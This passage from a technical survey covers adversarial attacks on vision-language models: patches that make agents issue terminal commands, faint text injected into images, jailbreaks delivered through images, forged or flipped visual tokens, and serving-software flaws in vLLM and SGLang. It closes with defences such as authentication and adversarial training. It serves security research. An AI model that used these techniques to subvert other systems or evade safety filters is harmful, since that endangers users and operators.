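In a separate test of position, the patch produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original place on the page, but in none of 96 attempts at eight shifted positions. A different window size or a late-loading banner could cause such a shift. Training the patch at random positions might make it less sensitive to shifts, but the search would take longer.

The 20.3% is also an average over conditions that favoured the attacker. Every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, and more than half of the successes came from Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model. Still, an attacker who posts copies of an image widely doesn't need a high success rate. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, even one success in a million would compromise hundreds of machines.

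### Writing the instruction in the picture

An attacker who wants a model to follow an instruction can also write it in the image. Zhu compared the two methods at equal pixel budgets. The written instruction was to name a chosen wrong breed instead of describing the image. Zhu's program looks for an area of nearly uniform colour and writes the letters there by shifting their pixels by the full budget. The table shows how often the model gave the chosen answer, using each method's best result.

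| Budget | Faint text | Noise, through preprocessing | Noise, added after preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

The text needs no gradients or surrogate model. Letters are broad, connected shapes, so they should survive resizing better than fine noise. However, the comparison is biased toward text, because Zhu built the noise on a single surrogate, and attacks on several encoders at once transfer much better. Noise would probably also have done far better if it had been built with the target's own weights.

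Text in an image also works only if the model is capable enough to follow it. The smaller LLaVA models in Zhu's tests could read the words but didn't follow them. Optimised noise doesn't require this ability, so improvements in reading and following instructions favour text, which is the easier attack to make.

Faint text has the same trade-off between strength and visibility as noise. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), one version of the attack succeeded 18% of the time at the least visible setting, rising to 52% and then 64% as the text became easier to see. Letters are clearer to the model when placed on uniform areas of an image, but people also notice changes most easily there.

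Putting the text in an image may not help a user who wants to jailbreak a model. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, a Cisco study, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts, both as typed text and as images of black letters on a white background. They had switched off the extra filters around the three commercial models.

| Model | Typed text | Text in image, best font size | Text in image, 6-pixel font |
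|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |

On every model, typing the text worked at least as well as putting it in an image. Text in an image is more useful to an attacker who can't type into the conversation, or whose typed prompts a filter would block.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also distorted images containing text in a 20-pixel font. Moderate blur and random noise had little effect on the attack's success rate, but a 30° rotation roughly halved it on Mistral, from 74.5% to 37.7%. On Claude, rotation cut the rate by more than half, from 18.0% to 8.3%, although they describe Claude as less affected by rotation. Heavy blur reduced the rate on Claude to 0.7%.

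The second part of the study, published on Cisco's blog as *Reading Between the Pixels*, combines text in an image with optimised noise. The researchers took text that was too small, blurred or rotated to work and changed each pixel value by at most 12.5% of its range. They optimised these changes to move the image's embedding towards that of the typed prompt in four public embedding models, without access to the target models' internals.

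The 50 prompts tested all worked on both GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed on both as degraded images. After optimisation, heavily blurred images succeeded on Claude 28% of the time. Empty replies fell from 39 to 14, so Claude could evidently read more of the text. GPT-4o also read 6-pixel text better after optimisation, but this mostly led to refusals, which rose from 10 to 28, and only one prompt succeeded. On Claude, by contrast, refusals of rotated text fell from 27 to 19 and attack success rose by 22 percentage points.

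Cisco concludes that an attacker could send instructions that a model can read but people and text-recognition filters can't. The gain on blurred images is too large to be luck, given how rarely such images worked before. It is less certain that people and filters can't read the instructions, because Cisco doesn't report testing the finished images on either. A person would still see a suspicious page of blurred writing, so the method suits a user evading an automatic filter better than a stranger hiding a message in a holiday photograph.

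### Hiding part of one's own photograph

People can use the same techniques to protect themselves. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, alter a photograph so that a VLM overlooks a chosen region while friends can still see it, which blurring or masking wouldn't allow. In the encoder's early layers, their search reduces the attention that other tokens pay to the region and shrinks the region's value vectors:

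minimise Σⱼ ( Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ + λ‖vⱼ‖ ), with j running over the patches to hide

In a test on 1,000 photographs, the models were asked whether the hidden object was in the picture. They had recognised every object before the photographs were altered. Afterwards, LLaVA-1.5 reported 1.7% of the objects, BLIP-2 6.1% and InstructBLIP 10.5%. Preparing a picture took between one and just over four minutes on average.

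Those results come from perturbations with no limit on how much each pixel could change, and the changes are visible in smooth areas such as sky. With a limit of 20/255, BLIP-2 still found 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP found 39.6%. The attack also affected the rest of the picture. The hidden objects filled more than 60% of the average image, and captions from before and after the change had an average similarity of 0.51 for LLaVA and 0.30 for the other two models, on a scale where identical captions score 1.

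The photograph's owner also faces a harder task than most attackers, who may need only one model to misread an image once. To keep a detail private, the owner needs every model to miss it, including models that don't exist yet. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues built each image with the encoder of the model they tested, but someone who posts a picture online doesn't know which models will process it or how the website will resize and compress it first.

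## Attackers who can reach the hidden tokens

Someone who supplies only an image cannot write to V. In the simplest installations, neither can anyone else, because a single program computes the visual tokens and passes them to the language model on the same machine. An attacker can reach the tokens when an operator splits that program across machines, stores its intermediate results, or lets customers send their own tokens.

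| Where tokens become reachable | Who could change them | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Connection from a device to a cloud server | Someone on the network between them | Altered tokens ruin accuracy in benchmark tests, but not yet on a live service |
| Connection from an encoder server to a language-model server | Someone inside the operator's network | One serving program accepted messages from anyone who could connect. The known exploit runs code and doesn't forge tokens |
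| Cache of processed images | Another customer of the same server | Software flaws could return results for the wrong image |
| Retrieval store that keeps visual tokens | Someone who can write to the store | Plausible only |
| Server that accepts ready-made tokens | A customer with permission to send them | The interface exists, and malformed inputs could crash it. Steering a model through it is plausible |

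### Rewriting tokens between a device and the cloud

The best evidence comes from Vision Token Manipulation (Zhang et al., July 2026). The study assumes an attacker who has no access to the model but can change the visual tokens V as they travel from the device that computes them to the cloud server that runs the language model. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. The study tested four ways of changing randomly chosen tokens, usually 10% of the total.

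| Manipulation | New value of token vᵢ | How far the token moves |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The value of another chosen token | At most the two tokens' combined length |
| Masking | 0 | Its own length |
| Noise | vᵢ + ‖vᵢ‖₂ εᵢ | About √d times its length |
| Sign flip | −vᵢ | Twice its length |

These changes are large. The 10% budget limits how many tokens change, but not how far each one moves. If all tokens are equally long, flipping a tenth of them moves V as a whole by 2 × √0.1, or 63% of its own length. The noise, as the formula defines it, is far larger still. Zhang and colleagues describe it as consistent with the token's original scale, which would be true only if they also divided it by √d, so their code may differ from the formula.

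They tried the manipulations on six open models and four benchmarks: OCRBench (reading text in images), MMBench (general multiple-choice questions), HallusionBench (yes-or-no questions designed to mislead) and MathVista (visual mathematics). The table shows accuracy on MMBench with 10% of the tokens changed. In the last column, the attacker uses a search to choose which tokens to flip, instead of choosing them at random.

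| Model | Unaltered | Permutation | Masking | Noise | Random sign flip | Selected sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.54% | 76.39% | 74.14% | 49.77% | 2.01% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.87% | 79.56% | 24.69% | 62.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.39% | 87.77% | 88.31% | 32.43% | 0.23% | 0.08% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.03% | 79.56% | 80.03% | 78.25% | 27.24% | 25.00% |
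| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.20% | 81.03% | 81.42% | 80.11% | 79.72% | 80.01% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.99% | 85.75% | 86.53% | 86.15% | 86.46% | 86.22% |

Random sign flips took Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 88.39% to 0.23% and left InternVL3.5-38B almost untouched, at 86.46%.

A score of 0.23% is too low to be explained by the loss of the image alone, because the same Qwen model still answered 13.31% of the questions correctly when Zhang and colleagues set every visual token to zero. On HallusionBench, where guessing would get about half the answers right, flipping a tenth of the tokens reduced the two smaller Qwen models to exactly 0%. Models that score so far below guessing have probably stopped producing answers that the scoring software can read. The attack on Qwen is therefore closer to sabotage than to deception, and a user would probably notice it at once.

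Zhang and colleagues attribute InternVL's resistance to its architecture and to how it combines images with text, but they didn't test this explanation. The 38B model's accuracy on MMBench still fell to 74.85% with half the tokens flipped and to 10.60% with all of them flipped. The 4B model's accuracy fell to 27.24% with only a tenth of the tokens flipped.

Shuffling the tokens reverses the ranking of the two families. When every token was out of place, InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy on OCRBench fell from 86.6% to 26.4%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell only from 84.0% to 78.7%. Neither family is generally robust to changed tokens.

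### Choosing which tokens to flip

An attacker with no access to the model can't calculate which tokens matter most for the answer. Zhang and colleagues use a stand-in that needs only V, a single round of self-attention with no learned weights:

Attn(V) = softmax(VVᵀ / √d) V

Each token gets a number wᵢ between 0 and 1 that says how far to flip it:

ṽᵢ = (1 − 2wᵢ) vᵢ

At wᵢ = 0 the token stays as it was, at 0.5 it becomes zero, and at 1 it points the opposite way. The search then solves

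maximise ‖Attn(Ṽ) − Attn(V)‖² − λ Σᵢ wᵢ ‖vᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖²

where Ṽ contains the partly flipped tokens. The second term discourages the choice of long tokens. They dominate the first term, but the language model rescales its inputs, so their length may matter little to the answer. After 30 steps, the attacker completely flips the tokens with the highest wᵢ and leaves the rest alone.

The search adds little in most cases. It beat random flips in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in four and did worse in four. Only three gains exceeded five percentage points. The largest was on HallusionBench, where InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy was 73.40% with random flips and 52.31% with selected ones. The paper's headline drop of up to 88.31%, which is in percentage points, comes from selected flips on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but random flips did almost as much damage.

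Neither version would noticeably slow the connection. Selecting the tokens took about 36 milliseconds and picking them at random took 0.06 milliseconds, compared with 1.7 seconds to send the tokens over 5G and 6.1 seconds over 4G. But the experiments ran on data-centre GPUs, which someone who controls a router may not have.

### How realistic the interception is

The attacker in this study could do more than change V. The message that carries V also carries the user's question, so someone who can rewrite the tokens could also rewrite the question, and someone who controls the return path could replace the answer. Zhang and colleagues leave the question alone because changes to text are easier to detect. Changing only V makes sense if the operator protects or inspects the text but not the tokens.

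The attacker also has to get past the connection's encryption. TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, prevents someone on the network from reading the tokens or changing them unnoticed. The attacker therefore needs an unprotected link, a stolen key or control of a machine that decrypts the traffic along the way.

It is also unclear how many services will send visual tokens from devices. At 16 bits per number, LLaVA-1.5's tokens for one image take up 4.7 megabytes, about 14 times the size of the uncompressed resized image. Splitting the model this way saves the server some computation but uses more bandwidth, unless the device drops or compresses tokens before sending them.

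### Servers that accept ready-made tokens

Some servers let customers submit visual tokens directly. *Multimodal Inputs*, part of the manual for vLLM, a popular open-source program that runs language models, describes how. The customer supplies a block of numbers, called an embedding, in place of the image. For LLaVA-1.5, its dimensions are 1 × 576 × 4,096. A customer can send the embedding over the internet as encoded text in the image_embeds field, and the server passes it to the language model without running the vision encoder. For Qwen3-VL, the embedding must also contain the extra image features that the model uses in deeper layers, so the sender controls those too.

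The feature is off unless the operator starts the server with --enable-mm-embeds. The manual warns operators to enable it only for trusted users, because an embedding of the wrong shape may crash the server.

This warning matches a flaw listed as CVE-2025-62372 in a public catalogue of security flaws. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, vLLM checked how many dimensions an embedding had but not the size of each one. A block of 1 × 576 × 5,000 numbers would pass the check because it has three dimensions, then fail when vLLM tried to insert it among word vectors of 4,096 numbers. The failure stopped the whole engine, which cut off service for every other customer. Models that didn't support embedding inputs crashed too.

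GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) rates the severity at 6.5 out of 10, with no effect on confidentiality or integrity. The flaw was present from version 0.5.5, which introduced image embeddings, until version 0.11.1 fixed it in November 2025. For older versions, OSV lists two workarounds, restricting access with a key or refusing all images, audio and video. Neither disables embeddings alone, so on those versions anyone who could send an image could apparently also send an embedding.

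Several related flaws involve sparse tensors, a compact format that lists only the nonzero numbers and their positions. If a listed position lies outside the tensor, expanding the tensor to its full size can write to memory that belongs to something else. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) describes this problem for text embeddings, where it could let an attacker run code on the server. The first fix only turned the feature off by default, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), and image embeddings lacked the check until version 0.13.0. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* reports that until version 0.26.0, simultaneous requests could still get an invalid text embedding past the check.

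All these attacks use malformed data to crash the software or corrupt its memory. To steer the model, an attacker would instead run a gradient search on a copy of it to find a well-formed embedding, which would pass every check for malformed data. The flaws show that customers could reach the language model's input vectors, but not that anyone used this access to control a model's answers.

### Separate encoder servers

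Large operators often run the vision encoder and the language model on different machines to scale each one separately. NVIDIA's serving system, Dynamo, supports this arrangement. According to its *vLLM Multimodal* documentation, the language-model side first checks a cache for an image's tokens. If they aren't there, it requests them from an encoder server, receives them over the internal network and saves a copy. Operators must explicitly enable all image, audio and video input, and NVIDIA compares this setting to vLLM's option for embeddings.

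These connections usually rely on a private network for security. vLLM's *Security*, a guide for operators, says traffic between a deployment's machines is insecure by default. The underlying PyTorch component sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. An intruder who reaches that network could plausibly replace visual tokens in transit.

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported in March 2026 that SGLang, another serving program, accepted messages without authentication on the connection between its encoder and language model. SGLang also unpacked these messages with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions to run, so anyone who could reach the port could take over the process. Orca Security, whose researcher found the flaw, notes that the operator must have enabled the feature for the attack to work,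 and had seen no exploitation when it published its account. Version 0.5.10 fixed the flaw.

Someone who can run code on the server can change V, but also the model's weights, its replies and its logs. Forged tokens would have mattered more if SGLang had used a safe data format but still left out authentication. An intruder then couldn't have run code, but might have been able to answer a request for one image with tokens of their choice.

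### Caches and retrieval stores

A cache attack usually gives less control over V than an attack on a connection. Suppose the server confuses two images and returns the saved tokens of one when a customer asks about the other. The attacker has replaced all of V, but only with tokens that the encoder computed from a real image.

vLLM had a flaw of this kind until version 0.9.0. It identified each image by a hash, a short code computed from the data, but left out the image's width and height. As GitLab's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) explains, a 30 × 100 image and a 100 × 30 image with the same sequence of pixel bytes could get the same hash. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* says that an attacker could use this to poison the cache. The attack would be awkward in practice, because the attacker needs the victim's exact pixel data in a different shape, and the wrong image would then look like a scrambled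 version of the right one.

A more serious report concerns LMCache, which stores a language model's intermediate results for reuse. According to *Submit #831641*, which a user submitted to the vulnerability database VulDB, LMCache shortened image identifiers to 16 bits. That allows only 65,536 values, so among about 300 different images there is a 50% chance that two share an identifier. The model could then answer one customer's question using another customer's picture. A second VulDB submission raises a similar concern about SGLang, which looks up saved embeddings by a hash of the image's features.

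Customers of a vLLM server can also choose an image's cache identifier, which saves the server from hashing a large file. vLLM warns that if two customers choose the same identifier for different images, both get results for whichever image arrived first. If a shop uses its product numbers as identifiers, for example, an attacker could guess one and submit a different picture under it before the shop does.

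The identifiers also work for ready-made embeddings. If a server accepts embeddings and its cache treats them like ordinary images, an attacker could plausibly store arbitrary vectors under an identifier that a victim will use later. The attacker would not be limited to embeddings of real images and would not need access to the victim's connection. This attack is inferred from the documentation and has not been demonstrated.

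Retrieval stores pose a similar but more speculative risk. Most image retrieval systems keep one summary vector per image and use it only to find matches. Changing that vector affects which image the system retrieves, but the encoder still computes V from the retrieved file. An attacker with write access to the store could edit the visual tokens the language model receives only if the store kept those tokens to avoid encoding each image again.

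### Reading tokens without changing them

An eavesdropper or a dishonest cloud provider may want to see the user's picture rather than alter the answer. Visual tokens give only limited privacy. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, reconstructed images from the tokens that a device sends partway through an image classifier. Shuffling the tokens cut an ordinary decoder's average similarity score from 0.700 to 0.246 (identical images score 1). But the shuffled tokens still contained traces of their original positions. A second network used these traces to reorder them, which restored the reconstruction quality to about that of unshuffled tokens. Similar traces in Qwen's tokens may be why its models tolerate shuffling so well.

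Dropping tokens protected the picture better but lowered the classifier's accuracy. Leggio and colleagues also retrained the device's half of the network without position information, which kept the similarity score below 0.4 on their main model with little loss of accuracy. LLaVA's tokens pass through more layers and a projector, so reconstructions from them may be better or worse.

Another option is to add random noise before transmission, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that noise strong enough to hide the data usually makes the rest of a language model produce nonsense. They recommend encrypting the transmitted values. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers, but not a cloud provider that has to decrypt the tokens to use them.

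### What tokens add for someone who has the weights

The owner of an open model can carry out a hidden-token attack more easily than anyone else, but gains the least from it. The owner can already fine-tune away the model's refusals, edit its weights, or change its output before anyone sees it.

The attack may still be useful to an insider who wants to avoid detection. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the model files match their published checksums. It can also affect a single request and leave the logged question looking normal. But an insider with that much access could often replace the logged reply or the image just as easily.

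If the host of an open model accepts embeddings but doesn't let customers change the weights, a customer can still optimise an embedding on a private copy of the model and send it to the host. The two models are identical, so the attack doesn't have to transfer to a different model. A filter that inspects uploaded pictures won't catch it, because the customer doesn't upload a picture.

The attack is worthwhile only if the hosted version has something that the customer's private copy lacks, such as access to tools, confidential instructions or other people's data. A customer who only wants harmful text can get it from the private copy. If the host has fine-tuned the model privately, the embedding may work less well on the hosted version.

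An attacker with access to the server may not need hidden tokens either. vLLM lists an address for updating the model's weights among those that its standard access key doesn't protect. An attacker who can use it to install different weights can affect every customer's later requests, so an operator should block access to that address before defending against attacks through embeddings.

### Defences for each boundary

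For a connection between two machines that trust each other, the appropriate defence is to authenticate the messages. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender attaches a short code computed from the key and everything that matters:

code = MAC(key, request number, shape, V, question)

The receiver recalculates the message authentication code (MAC) and rejects the message if the two codes differ. Without the key, an attacker can't compute a valid code for changed tokens, so all four of Zhang and colleagues' manipulations would fail, including permutation, which leaves every value intact. The request number stops an attacker from reusing old tokens, provided the receiver rejects repeats. Including the question in the calculation stops an attacker from attaching valid tokens to different text.

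TLS already authenticates everything sent over a single connection. A separate authentication code is useful when tokens pass through a proxy that decrypts them or sit in a cache before use.

Authentication shows which device sent the tokens but can't show that they came from an image, because a user who controls the device also controls its key and can sign any vectors. The reliable remedy is to accept only images and run the encoder on the server. This limits the attacker to tokens that some image can produce, though pixel attacks still work. The extra computation is usually modest, because the encoder is a small part of most models. Users have to send the image itself, but the reconstruction results suggest that sending tokens instead would protect their privacy less than it seems to.

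Operators who need to accept embeddings should limit who can send them. vLLM's access key isn't enough because, according to vLLM's guide, requests to the /invocations address can reach the same functions without the key. The guide recommends putting the server behind a proxy that forwards requests only to approved addresses, and keeping internal connections on an isolated network.

Checks on the data mainly help prevent crashes. The server can reject data with the wrong shape, invalid sparse positions or values that aren't finite numbers. It can also limit the data's size, but vLLM's default maximum of 2 gibibytes is about 450 times the size of LLaVA's tokens for one image and only protects memory.

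Range checks on token length would catch some of Zhang and colleagues' manipulations. Masked tokens have a length of zero, and noise that follows the published formula makes tokens dozens of times too long. A sign flip doesn't change a token's length, so the server would have to check its direction instead. Tests that examine one token at a time can't detect permutation. An attacker who knows the limits can also search for harmful tokens within them.

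Caches need identifiers that nobody else can guess or reproduce. The safest choice on a shared vLLM server is to let the software hash each image, or to use long random identifiers. vLLM can also mix a secret salt for each customer into the hashes for its cache of the language model's results. This doesn't replace unpredictable identifiers, because according to the guide, identifier collisions also affect the cache of encoder outputs, and the salt is described as separating only the language model's cache.

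## Using each kind of perturbation to train and test models

Developers can run these attacks on their own models and train the models to withstand them. The standard method, adversarial training, combines two searches that pull in opposite directions:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, q, y) ], with δ inside its budget

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the loss L is high when the model gives the correct reply y a low probability. The inner search holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer search then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Because the weights keep changing, the developer has to compute new perturbations for every batch.

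When the aim is to prevent jailbreaks, y is a refusal and the inner search looks for a perturbation that makes the model comply. Developers usually add ordinary questions and answers to the training data, because otherwise the model can lower its loss by refusing everything. The inner search is normally a few steps of PGD, which may miss the worst perturbation, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness even within the perturbation budget.

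### Where to run the inner search

Each inner step takes a forward and a backward pass, roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step. Three inner steps therefore bring the total to about four times that of ordinary training, and ten bring it to about eleven times. Ordinary training of CLIP already takes a lot of computation, and *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) estimates the usual extra computation at five to ten times that amount.

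| Inner search | What each step has to run | What the training can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, objective on the text | Encoder, projector and language model | Small pixel changes, for the kinds of question in the training data |
| Pixels, objective on the encoder's features | Encoder only | Small pixel changes, whatever the question |
| Vectors at the language model's input | Language model only | Image and text attacks that have similar effects to the vectors |
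| Vectors in a deeper layer | The layers after the change | Any attack that produces similar internal states |

A search in a deeper layer can skip everything before that layer. LLaVA-1.5's language model has 32 layers, so a search that changes the output of layer 8 runs only the last 24 at each step. This saves a quarter of the language model's computation and all of the encoder's, which is usually small. A search that changes the output of layer 30 runs only two layers, but most of the model's processing happens before that point.

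Hidden perturbations save much more computation when they replace a search for adversarial text. GCG, a standard text attack, tries out replacement words, which took 512 forward passes per step in Rando and colleagues' experiments. Researchers began training on hidden perturbations to avoid this computation. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) traces the development through three papers from 2024. Mazeika and colleagues generated adversarial text during training, which was slow. Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed the word vectors instead, and Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed a language model's deeper states, a method called latent adversarial training.

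### Pixel training and hidden-layer training compared

Weng and colleagues ran both kinds of training on the same VLM. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. For a harmful request, the preferred reply y⁺ is a refusal and the rejected reply y⁻ is a harmful answer. The adversarial version of the loss is

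−log σ( β · [ A(y⁺) − A(y⁻) ] ), where A(y) = log p(y | x + δ, q) − log p_ref(y | x, q)

Here β is a constant, σ is the sigmoid function and p_ref is the probability under a reference model, a fixed copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. The inner search chooses δ to make y⁻ as likely as possible. The loss falls when the trained model favours the refusal more strongly than the reference model does, even with the perturbation in its own input.

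The reference model can also go through adversarial training first. Weng and colleagues tested the adversarially trained reference model alone, the adversarial loss alone, and the two together, which they call Adversary-Aware DPO.

The training set had 200 harmful image-text pairs: 80 came from a multimodal benchmark, 40 combined a written request with a blank image, and 80 used pictures that came from an image generator or had the request written in them. Another 500 ordinary examples were meant to preserve the model's usefulness. The inner search changed the image in the pixel version and the language model's internal vectors at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in the hidden version.

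The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The image attack uses the model's gradients to build a separate image for each of 200 harmful requests. The text attack combines a written jailbreak prompt with an image. MM-Vet measures general usefulness.

| Training | Image attack succeeds | Text attack succeeds | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 42.0% | 29.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 33.0% | 9.6% | 28.9 |
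| Adversarial loss only, pixels | 8.5% | 9.1% | 28.9 |
| Adversarial loss only, hidden layers | 31.5% | 14.9% | 28.9 |
| Adversarial reference only, pixels | 1.0% | 2.4% | 23.3 |
| Adversarial reference only, hidden layers | 2.5% | 1.6% | 23.4 |
| Both, pixels | 0.5% | 0.2% | 24.2 |
| Both, hidden layers | 2.0% | 2.2% | 25.1 |

When training uses both components, it is hard to tell which kind of perturbation protects better against the image attack, because success rates of 0.5% and 2.0% are one and four successes in 200 requests. The difference is large when only the loss is adversarial. Training with hidden perturbations then did hardly better than ordinary DPO against the image attack and worse against the text attack. Weng and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to particular patterns in its hidden layers.

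Most of the protection and most of the lost usefulness come from the adversarial reference model. Weng and colleagues think this reference model may make the final model more cautious with harmless questions.

On LLaVA-1.6, pixel training with both components cut the image attack's success rate from 48.5% to 0.5%, while ordinary DPO cut it to 7.0% and hidden training to 10.5%. Hidden training preserved usefulness better than pixel training, perhaps because it changed the model less. Its MM-Vet score was 42.6, compared with 37.6 for pixel training and 43.1 for the original model.

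The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing visual tokens, because the hidden perturbations covered the image and the text together. On LLaVA-1.6, text attacks succeeded 24.9% of the time after training with hidden perturbations and 8.4% after training with pixel perturbations, even though covering the text should have helped the model resist these attacks.

The published list of training settings gives no size limit for either kind of perturbation, so one search may have been much stronger than the other. Weng and colleagues also report only the total computing time for all their experiments, at least 768 GPU-hours, so the study can't show which method takes less computing time.

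### Training on stand-ins for an image

Hidden perturbations gave much better results in a study that placed them at the language model's input. SafeMLLM, the method in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, inserts one block of adjustable vectors before each harmful request and another after it. The first block replaces an adversarial image and the second replaces adversarial text, but neither has to correspond to a real image or real words.

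The inner search makes an agreeing phrase more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to a refusal. Lowering only the refusal's probability can make the model write nonsense. The outer step then trains the projector and language model to refuse, leaving the vision encoder unchanged.

The researchers compared SafeMLLM with two other methods, R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues) and CAT (Xhonneux and colleagues). They used R2D2 and CAT to train the language model on its own and then reconnected it to the vision encoder. The table gives attack success rates averaged over six older VLMs.

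| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised image (ImgJP) | 64.0% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Optimised text (GCG) | 59.0% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Request written in the image (FigStep) | 35.0% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |

Training on text alone gave some protection against image attacks, and CAT, which perturbs word vectors, gave more than R2D2, which searches for actual text. On InstructBLIP-13B, leaving out SafeMLLM's first block, the vectors in the image's position, raised the image attack's success rate from 0% to 23%, while leaving out the second raised it only to 1%. The first block evidently provided most of the protection on that model.

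SafeMLLM may have done better than Weng and colleagues' hidden training because its vectors enter where an image's tokens would and pass through every layer, as a real attack does. But the studies also used different objectives, data and attacks, so this is only a plausible explanation. Neither study tested its trained models by overwriting their visual tokens, the attack that hidden training resembles most.

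### Hardening the vision encoder

A developer can also train only the vision encoder and put it back into an existing VLM. According to Fu's *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), TeCoA (2023) was the first defence of this kind for CLIP. TeCoA perturbs an image and trains the encoder to match it to the text of its correct label, such as "dog". This makes CLIP a more robust classifier, but it loses much of what it had learned about other kinds of image.

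FARE, from 2024, needs no labels. With E₀ for the original encoder and E for the new one, it solves

minimise over E: the average of max over δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖²

The inner search is a pixel attack on the encoder, and the outer search trains a new encoder to keep its features for attacked images close to the original encoder's features for clean ones. Because the new encoder's features stay close to the original's, a VLM can use the new encoder without retraining.

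Wang, Zhang and colleagues added captions to this objective in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (July 2026). Their method, DAFT, also requires an attacked image to be more similar to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch, by a set margin. Using the most similar wrong caption gave an average attacked caption score of 41.5 at 2/255. Using the least similar one gave 6.7, barely above the ordinary encoder's 5.9.

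TeCoA and FARE were retrained on the same photographs, and each encoder was put into LLaVA-1.5-7B. Caption quality is the average CIDEr score over two datasets, and accuracy is the average over four sets of questions.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 55.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
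| TeCoA | 64.7 | 20.9 | 12.6 | 43.0% | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 30.6 | 18.8 | 48.1% | 23.6% | 15.2% |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 32.7 | 20.6 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 16.6% |

Under attack, DAFT scores about two points higher than FARE on captioning and one percentage point higher on questions, but its clean scores are slightly lower. All three hardened encoders do far better than CLIP under attack, but the attacks still lower their scores a lot. With DAFT, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 is 34.5% at 4/255. LLaVA scored 44.3% without any visual tokens in Zhang and colleagues' compression study, so an attacked image may still be worse than no image.

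One reason may be that DAFT computes its objective from CLIP's summary of the whole image, which LLaVA discards, so the training may protect the patch tokens less well.

In Double Visual Defense, Wang, Xie and colleagues started earlier, training a CLIP-style encoder from scratch on about 5.8 billion samples with perturbed images. This took a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained each of their encoders on two GPUs. Double Visual Defense then trained LLaVA to answer correctly when its images were perturbed by up to 8/255.

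| Model | COCO captions, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| New encoder only | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| New encoder and second stage | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

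The new encoder has an advantage in this comparison because it is larger than the others and takes higher-resolution images. However, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* supports the conclusion with a fairer test, which compared an adversarially pretrained encoder of the same size as CLIP with a version of FARE retrained at the same resolution. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, average caption scores were 41.6 with the pretrained encoder and 13.0 with FARE. An encoder trained adversarially on labelled images alone scored 7.3, so pretraining on images with text also seems to matter.

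Both studies found that adversarial training of the whole VLM fails when it starts from ordinary CLIP. Wang, Xie and colleagues got a model that didn't work at all. In the other study, the average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the strongest attack dropped to zero. When it started from a robust encoder, the same training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%. A developer who can run only one stage should therefore harden the encoder.

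### Tokens altered after the encoder

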